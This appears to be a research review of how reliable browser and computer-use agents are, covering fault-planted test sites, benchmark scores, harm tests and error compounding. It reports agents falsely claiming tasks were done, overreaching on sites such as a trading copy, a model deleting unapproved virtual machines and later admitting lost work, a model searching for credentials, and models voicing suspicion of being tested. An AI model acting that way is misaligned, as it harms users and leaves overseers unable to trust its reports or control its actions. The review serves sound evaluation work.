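Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks and also overreached most often, in about 75 of its 519 runs on the changed sites (one in seven). This may be partly because a failure counts as overreach only if the agent completed the requested part of the task. An agent that gets better at finishing tasks could therefore overreach more often, unless it also becomes more careful about the rest of the site.

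Overreach made up about 40% of the classified failures on the copy of Robinhood, compared with 5% on the copy of Gmail. That is worrying because an unrequested change to a trading account can cost the user money.

### How people did on the same sites

To check that the changed sites were fair, Yin and colleagues had people attempt 140 of the tasks in both versions. On the first attempt, people passed 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% on the changed ones. When they repeated each task immediately after a reset, they passed 80.7% and 75.0%, which narrowed the gap from 10.0 points to 5.7. The complications mainly added effort. The median time for a first attempt rose from 76 to 82 seconds, and the number of recorded clicks, keystrokes and similar events rose from 37 to 47.

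The agents' pass rates fell about two to three times as much as people's did on their first attempt. Yin and colleagues emphasise the comparison with people's second attempt, where the agents' fall was three to five times as large. But the agents had no earlier attempt to learn from, so people's first attempts are a fairer comparison.

The human figures are also fairly uncertain. Only four people, all collaborators on the research, made the main recordings, and their first-attempt pass rates on the normal sites ranged from 60 to 89%. When others repeated a sample of the tasks, the outcome matched the first attempt only 68.6% of the time. The changed sites were difficult for people too, who passed 66.4% of their sample of tasks at the first attempt, but the best agent did worse, passing 44.5% of all the changed tasks.

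### Do agents do this on ordinary websites?

The researchers chose the complications to be difficult, so the 22.9-point fall doesn't predict the effect across the web as a whole. The size of the fall depends heavily on the mix of complications. The pass rate fell by 51.5 points in tasks where the only complication was a request that silently failed, compared with 4.8 points where it was a set of decoys. These groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a separate experiment supports it. The pass rate fell steadily for all three agents tested as the software blocked more requests and showed forged success messages for them.

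Real websites do sometimes display "Saved" before the server has stored anything, but Yin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. If it is rare, BreakingWeb exaggerates how often agents are misled by it. But forged messages don't explain the whole result. When the researchers removed the three largest groups of complications (decoys, forged successes and outdated replies), each text agent's pass rate still fell by 10 to 19 points. When they repeated 140 of the task pairs three times with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, pass rates fell by about 27 points on average, so the effect isn't due to chance in a single run.

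A more serious gap is that Yin and colleagues classified failures only on the changed sites. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) helps fill this gap with six Russian-language sites without planted faults, including a grocery, a hotel search and a railway ticket office. Each site logs events such as choosing a date or paying. An agent that buys a train ticket at the wrong fare fails, even if it gets everything else right.

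With the browser-use harness, four models reported finishing 99 to 100% of the 152 tasks, but according to the logs they finished only 70 to 79%. Agents therefore report false successes on working websites too, although much less often than on BreakingWeb's changed sites. The models included GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than the versions Yin and colleagues tested, so updating the models hasn't been enough to solve the problem. But most of the models were small or cheap, and Emelyanov and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once.

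The harness made a large difference. In the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6-luna declared every task finished and the log confirmed 59%. In the OpenHands harness, the same model declared 64% finished and the log confirmed 63%. OpenHands may not have made the model more careful, because crashed runs also counted as not declared finished. Either way, a rate of false reports measured in browser-use, as in BreakingWeb, may not apply to a commercial product with its own harness.

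Some agents made the opposite mistake. The smaller of the two Fara models, which use screenshots, completed 63.8% of the tasks but did not report success on almost a quarter of the ones it completed. In a real shop, a user who saw no confirmation might place the order again and pay twice.

### Checking again before stopping

Yin and colleagues suggest that text agents should reread the relevant part of the website before declaring a task finished. For example, after submitting a return, the agent would open the order and check its status. They doubt that allowing more steps would help, since these agents usually stop on their own. They did not test rereading the site, but they had already instructed the agents to "verify the task is actually complete" before reporting. The high rate of belief failures suggests that a written instruction isn't enough and that the harness may have to enforce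 the check.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforced check of this kind at the software company Salesforce. Its agent used Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. Whenever the agent tried to stop, a language model separately checked the saved result. This checker received the user's instruction and the computer's files but none of the agent's reasoning, so a confident account of the work couldn't affect its verdict. It sent the agent back to fix any fault it found, up to three times. In one run, it found that only 8 of 14 events had been saved to the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder.

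The agent fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the check and 23.1% without it. The difference is only four tasks and could be partly due to chance. The check examined 76 faulty results and let 68 through. According to Yang and colleagues, only 14 of those contained the kind of fault it was designed to catch, such as a missing file or one saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values or errors of reasoning. The checker tended to read the source the same way as the agent and reach the same wrong answer.

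Rereading the site would probably have helped with the return, because the order's status would have shown that nothing had happened. It might not have helped Opus 4.7 with the kitchen product, because the order page would have shown the decoy it meant to buy. Similarly, an agent that believes a Flex fare is refundable can open the booking, see the word "Flex" and conclude that it succeeded.

A browser agent also has less evidence to check than Yang and colleagues' agent, which could read the saved files directly. On an airline's website, it can see only what the airline displays, which may be out of date. Some of BreakingWeb's complications return old data for this reason, so an agent may have to wait and check again. *AgentProofBench* (2026) examines programs that compare a service's data before and after a run. These programs don't rely on the page, but they need access to the service's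 data.

Another option is to check after every step. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a system for use on deceptive websites that predicts the effect of each action, then looks at the page and makes a new plan if it doesn't match the prediction. In an ordinary booking, this could reveal a wrong date before the agent reaches the payment page, whereas a check at the end would come after the user's card had been charged.

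## How often do agents act wrongly, and are newer models more reliable?

Developers usually sum up an agent's performance as a success rate, the share of runs that end with the task correctly done. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in use. Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 90%. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady one always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

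If a user has each agent repeat a task eight times, such as ordering the same groceries every week for two months, the erratic agent gets all eight orders right with probability 0.9^8, or 0.43. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. For the steady agent, pass^8 is 1 on nine of the ten tasks and 0 on the other, so it averages 0.90. The steady agent's user will soon learn which task to do by hand, but the erratic agent's user has to check every order.

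An agent is consistent if repeated runs of the same task end the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, measures this with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs of a task, and averages the result over all tasks. The formula is based on the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when a task succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Scores range from 0 for a task that succeeds half the time to 1 for a task that always ends the same way. The erratic agent therefore scores 0.8², or 0.64, and the steady agent scores 1, since the one task it can't do fails every time. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so consistency is of little use without a high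 success rate.

Testers have to estimate p from a handful of runs, which tends to inflate the agent's score. The Princeton study used five runs per task. With five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because all five often succeed even when each run's true chance of success is 90%.

A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The erratic agent has a pass@8 above 0.999, while the steady one scores 0.90. This measure suits programming, where a user can run an agent eight times and keep the code that works. It doesn't suit buying travel tickets, because the user can't simply discard the wrong purchases.

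### The best scores in late 2026

Agents now do very well on short tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, the best agent completed 90.2% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August. The test gives no partial credit.

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. They require about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld, according to Steel.dev, a vendor that collects published scores. One task is to submit an expense claim, and another is to choose a suite on a hotel booking page and stop before the user enters personal details.

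The benchmark's software compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and produces two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, treats full completion as the main result, but Steel.dev ranks agents by the partial score. The table shows some of the results Steel.dev listed in late November.

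| Agent | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | none listed | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
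| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The benchmark's authors |

For a purchase, the full completion rate is more useful than the partial score. An agent that reserves the right hotel room for the wrong night might pass 26 of 27 checkpoints and earn a partial score of 96%, even though the reservation is useless.

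The partial and full completion scores don't always rise together either. When Claude Opus 4.7 could issue several actions at once, its partial score stayed at about 49%, but its full completion score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 more time to think raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but it fully completed one fewer task.

Newer models finish more of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about twice as many as GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 completed about 50% more than Opus 4.8. These comparisons are rough, because different organisations ran the older and newer models, and the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading. Most of the other scores come from the companies that built the agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, reports that Astra scored only slightly higher than Opus 5 on the offline tasks, 72.6% against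 70.2%, both with partial credit.

Scores on ordinary web tasks, such as GPT-5.4's 93.4% on WebVoyager, tend to be higher because the tasks are shorter. The Astra launch page also cites Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from real websites, but only to show that Astra with an updated harness finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, not how many it gets right.

### When the scoring is wrong

The program or second model that decides whether a run succeeded can also make mistakes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check for such mistakes. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and automatic rules score each run. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in four setups that differed in the number of actions allowed and in whether the agent received written guidance. They then reviewed every run that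 the rules had marked as a failure, using screenshots, the site's records and the agent's final answer.

In each setup, the rules rejected 9 to 14 runs in which the agent had done what the user asked. Counting these runs as successes raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In some runs, the agent gave the right answer in the wrong format. In others, it made the requested change but the rule missed it, or it reached the right result but ended the run in a way the rule didn't accept.

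Scoring errors of this size can distort a comparison. In the setup without written guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions seemed to reduce the number of completed tasks from 49 to 43. The corrected counts were 58 and 57, so the higher limit made almost no difference.

The best setup completed only 38.2% of the tasks after the correction. The agents' real failures included scrolling back and forth, unfinished searches, premature answers and half-completed forms, which mostly waste the user's time. Written guidance raised the number of completed tasks from 57 to 63 at the longer limit. The agent completed 20 tasks only with the guidance and 14 others only without it. Some of these differences were probably ordinary variation between runs, which a single success rate can't show.

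The corrected figures may still be too high. Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs that the rules had passed, so their correction could only raise the score. A rule that checks only for the requested change would pass an agent that also made changes the user hadn't requested.

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates customer service. An agent talks to a customer, looks up records, and issues refunds or changes bookings. Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. They excluded those tasks from their own study, and success rates rose significantly for every agent they compared.

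The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked as failures. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which is what one would expect from the formula. A key that turned every success into a failure would change p to 1 − p, leaving (2p − 1)² the same.

### How often mistakes do harm

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it counted harmful mistakes separately from other failures. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report, describes a test of the model without safeguards. The test used 100 prompts that resembled the tasks OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email.

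Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly have been from about 7% to 21%. Users also had the model only with safeguards, mainly requests for confirmation, which OpenAI estimated reduced the risk by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly to all 13 errors, roughly one per 100 tasks would remain, though OpenAI doesn't report this figure. The result is now mostly of historical interest because Operator ran on a version of GPT-4o.

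OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later, similar test with much harder tasks. Agents worked with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The company ran each model with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default in OpenAI's products.

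| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to others | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

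The rate of unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate, so it is presumably a share of only those tasks in which a transaction could go wrong. These numbers are not comparable with Operator's 13 in 100, nor are they error rates for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke mistakes. Comparing the two newer models is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the policy to avoid unauthorised transactions, while Astra avoided most of them without it. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, but even with the policy on, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 of these cases.

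OpenAI also tested Anthropic's models on an internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower scores are better. According to the launch page, Astra scored 2.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Opus 5 scored 11.5%, Fable 5 scored 18.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%. All ran in a simple harness without the confirmation policy. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic deserves some scepticism, because OpenAI designed the benchmark and ran its competitors' models itself. It also acknowledges that the companies' safeguards and computer-use tools still differed. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is more convincing, because OpenAI had little reason to favour either model.

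### Why GPT-5.6 overstepped more often than GPT-5.5

Progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5. The finding comes from programming tasks inside OpenAI, not from browsing. OpenAI had each model redo the final turn of recorded earlier work, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reached level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

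In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. The model couldn't find them under the names it had, so it substituted three others without the user's approval, shut down their active processes and removed working files. It later reported that unsaved work might have been lost.

OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps more often than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at its highest reasoning settings. That would help explain how it could also complete about twice as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A persistent agent looks for another route when a page blocks it, and some of those routes involve actions the user never approved. The absolute rates were low, however, and in simulated ChatGPT conversations the model misrepresented its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

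Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar comparison. On 54,218 internal programming tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at level 3 or above (about one per 1,600 tasks), compared with 73 of Sol's (about one per 740). But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

There is also some doubt about whether Astra would behave as well in real work, because its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. The remaining cases could still include some in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

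### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues covered a longer period, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-5.6 or Astra. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning.

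The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when its tools fail, its data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
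- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm it does when that happens.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others, and the newest models weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one.

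The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in every model where this was possible. The remaining randomness came from sources such as tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the company's servers are. A small difference early in a run can lead the agent to choose a different word or action. An agent can therefore book the right flight one day and the wrong one the next, even if the request and the website haven't changed.

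Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many still had trouble when requests were reworded. The researchers give the invented example of a traveller who asks for a flight on "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" and gets the wrong booking. Testing each task with only one wording could miss such errors.

Calibration, one part of predictability, improved noticeably. The researchers asked each agent after a run how confident it was. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, but it may still be unable to distinguish its failed runs from its successful ones. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user decide which booking to check. Agents generally got better at distinguishing successes from failures on τ-bench but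 not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

The safety results were more encouraging. On τ-bench, the researchers looked for unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and attempts by the customer to get around company policy. Recent top models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all models. However, a language model identified the violations and could have made errors.

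The study's overall score probably understates progress for someone who only wants the right ticket. Only one ninth of the score measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome. Another two ninths measure whether the agent follows similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money, which matters less to a traveller. Two more ninths measure resistance to failing tools and changed formats, where most models were already close to the maximum. The score also leaves out safety, one of the areas with the clearest improvement, because the researchers didn't want an average to hide rare but severe failures. The lack of progress on consistent outcomes doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the scores, and it is the more worrying result for purchases.

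### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Measuring reliability separately from capability is useful until an agent is perfect, because it matters whether the agent always fails on the same tasks, which its developers can fix or block, or on different tasks each time. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would be consistent and could be certain of success every time. They consider it irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

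The size of this difference depends on the success rate. At 90%, average pass^8 can be between 0.43 and 0.90. At 99%, the range shrinks to between 0.92 and 0.99, and consistency can't fall below 0.96. The objection therefore becomes stronger as agents improve, and it may already be largely right for some short, routine tasks. It is much weaker for tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, where even the best agents fully complete fewer than half.

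A high success rate on a benchmark also may not carry over to real use. An agent might complete 99% of the benchmark's tasks as written and do much worse when users make the same requests in their own words. Repeating the benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run would use the same wording. Reliability also matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people can put up with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant whose output someone reviews, but not from an agent that works alone.

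## Why do small errors add up over long tasks?

A browser agent that books a flight has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose the booking takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the booking. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and all 50 with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so it fails at nearly four bookings in ten.

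An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at later steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. To complete 99% of the 50-step bookings, the agent would need p = 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.9998, or about one error in 5,000 steps.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
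|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 94% |

The last column is the average number of tool calls in an OSWorld 2.0 task. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of those tasks, which would mean about one fatal error per 360 calls. The real error rate per call is probably higher, because many wrong clicks do no harm.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the same equation for the length of the task. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Because a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes tasks ten times as long possible, testing single steps can make progress look slower than it is. But if the user wants the whole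 task done right 99% of the time, even the better agent can manage only 10 steps.

### The half-life of an agent

It's hard to say how many steps a real task has, because one harness may fill in a date with a single command while another needs six clicks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this by measuring a task's length by the time a person would need. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, however far it has already come. The predicted chance of completing an hour's work is then the same whether it counts as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

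If an agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. If h is the task length at which half of all runs succeed, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

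The formula also gives the length of task that an agent can do at any other success rate q, which is h × log2(1/q). This is about 32% of h for an 80% success rate, 15% for 90%, and 1.4% for 99%. An agent with a half-life of one hour could do tasks of only 52 seconds with 99% reliability. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% divides the length by ten, as does each additional nine.

Ord combined this with a trend reported by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. At the time, the half-lives of the best agents were doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would complete a given task 99% of the time about four years after they first completed it half the time. METR (2026) revised the measurements and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would shorten the wait to about a year and a half. Both estimates assume the formula holds at a 99%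 success rate, where nobody has tested it well.

### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert needs for each test task. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human's time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success.

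On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If that is its half-life, its 80% horizon should be 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, the formula gives a failure rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was around 20%.

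Part of the gap may be noise. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR put the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon at 110 to 1,268 minutes. At the lower end, the formula would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27. But other models deviate from the formula in the same direction. The formula makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it was four to six times shorter in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and almost eleven times shorter for Opus 4.5.

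The formula is therefore too optimistic about short tasks, the ones users would most like to hand over without checking. The size of the error is unknown at a 99% success rate. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 probably doesn't hold at that extreme, since extending it that far gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that there is too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

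### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

One possible explanation is that agents fail mostly near the start. An agent may be less likely to fail once it has understood the task and found the right page. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data by adding a parameter, a, to Ord's formula. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^a), where t is the length of the task and h is the half-life. If a is 1, this is Ord's formula, and if a is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on.

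Hamilton found values of *a* below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). With *a* at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too long. The new formula fitted the data about as well as METR's curve but gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

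Another explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and it never fails on them, however long they are, while on the hard half it has a half-life of 37 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds at all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 80%. On 289-minute tasks, it succeeds at all of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, so its overall rate is about 50%. This invented agent matches both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5, although its hazard is constant within every task.

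Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations when it slopes as gently as Opus 4.5's, but repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one equally demanding task of twice the length. If most of the risk of failure is at the start, two runs are harder than one long one, because the agent must get through the risky part twice.

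In METR's data, two runs were easier than this. For a typical leading model, both runs succeeded about as often as a single run on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao found no sign that the hazard falls. It may even rise, or human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. He also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that every run ended the same way in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent's success seems to depend heavily on which task it gets.

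The result has weak points. It assumes that long tasks are no more varied in difficulty than short ones. In METR's newer set, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears if only tasks that people were actually timed on are included. Zhao, the sole author, discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, which he then checked.

Longer tasks are riskier under either explanation. An agent that makes random errors has more chances to make one during a long booking, and an agent that can't handle a certain kind of page is more likely to encounter that kind of page. Running the task again can help only with the random errors.

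### From software to websites

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, so none of these half-lives applies directly to a browser agent. The time a person needs for a task may also be a worse guide to its difficulty on the web, where Atlas could fail at a calendar that takes a person seconds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, but its main analysis excludes benchmarks where task length barely predicts success, meaning that doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

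*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, even within software, agents did worse in "messier" environments, where they got no clear feedback or had to find relevant information on their own. Booking a flight is messy in both ways, because no error message appears when the agent picks the wrong fare and the refund rules are often on another page.

### When agents correct their mistakes, or repeat them

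The p^n formula also applies only if a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent may notice that it has picked the wrong month and go back. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. METR compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same failed action. On a booking site, an agent can usually correct a mistake for free only until it pays.

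Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning by the model. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, which can't happen if the error rate is constant.

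To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer conversation, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got the new turn wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and another error fits well in a text full of errors. Very large models coped with the length but still made more mistakes when the history contained more of them.

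Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning showed that they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Nearly all current browser agents use such models, so pure self-conditioning is probably a smaller danger now than in 2025. But an agent in the middle of a booking has to rely on its notes from earlier steps. If it wrongly noted that the Flex fare is refundable, later steps will build on that error, however carefully it reasons.

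The researchers also looked for the same pattern in failed runs from more realistic tests. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, about 33% of failures looked similar, for instance when an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. This figure is only a rough estimate, because they judged each failure by hand from other people's notes, and an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

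When asked to check their earlier total at every turn, some models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding the older turns worked better because it removed earlier mistakes from the model's input. Hiding turns is easy with a running total, where only the latest value matters, but a booking agent also needs the user's original conditions.

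### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence that errors need not add up comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAKER, a system built mainly at the technology company Cognizant, solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that made an error roughly once in a thousand moves, so on its own the model would have made about a thousand errors.

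MAKER gives every move to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and must return the next move and the resulting position. Without the rest of the history, it can't be confused by a long record or repeat old mistakes from it.

The system then generates several answers for the same move and accepts one only when it is three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^v), where v is the required lead in votes. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, which gives about a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. A lead of four would give about the same chance on a puzzle a thousand times as long, so the number of answers needed per move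 rises only slowly with the puzzle's length.

This works only if the copies don't all make the same mistake. In a trial, the researchers ran the model twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen positions and found none where it was wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

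Voting helped much less than in MAKER when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running totals, bringing only a marginal improvement. A likely reason is that all their votes came from a model given the same history, including its mistakes, whereas the copies in MAKER are given only the current position.

### Why voting is harder on a live website

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether a model can carry out a plan, so they put the plan in every prompt. They acknowledge that a short, ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. On an airline's website, however, the agent has to make the plan while it works, without knowing which pages or pop-ups will appear.

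The puzzle also has one right move in every position, so the system can count identical answers. A browser agent, though, might find the same flight by typing a date, clicking in the calendar or sorting a list, so three copies of the agent could propose three different but acceptable actions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to identify equivalent answers, but that model can make mistakes too.

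The puzzle also has no hidden information. The position of the disks is all the information a copy needs, and it changes only when the system makes a move. A web page, by contrast, shows only part of what matters. The fare can sell out between two votes, and the user's wish for a refundable ticket isn't on the page, so the harness would have to pass it on at every step.

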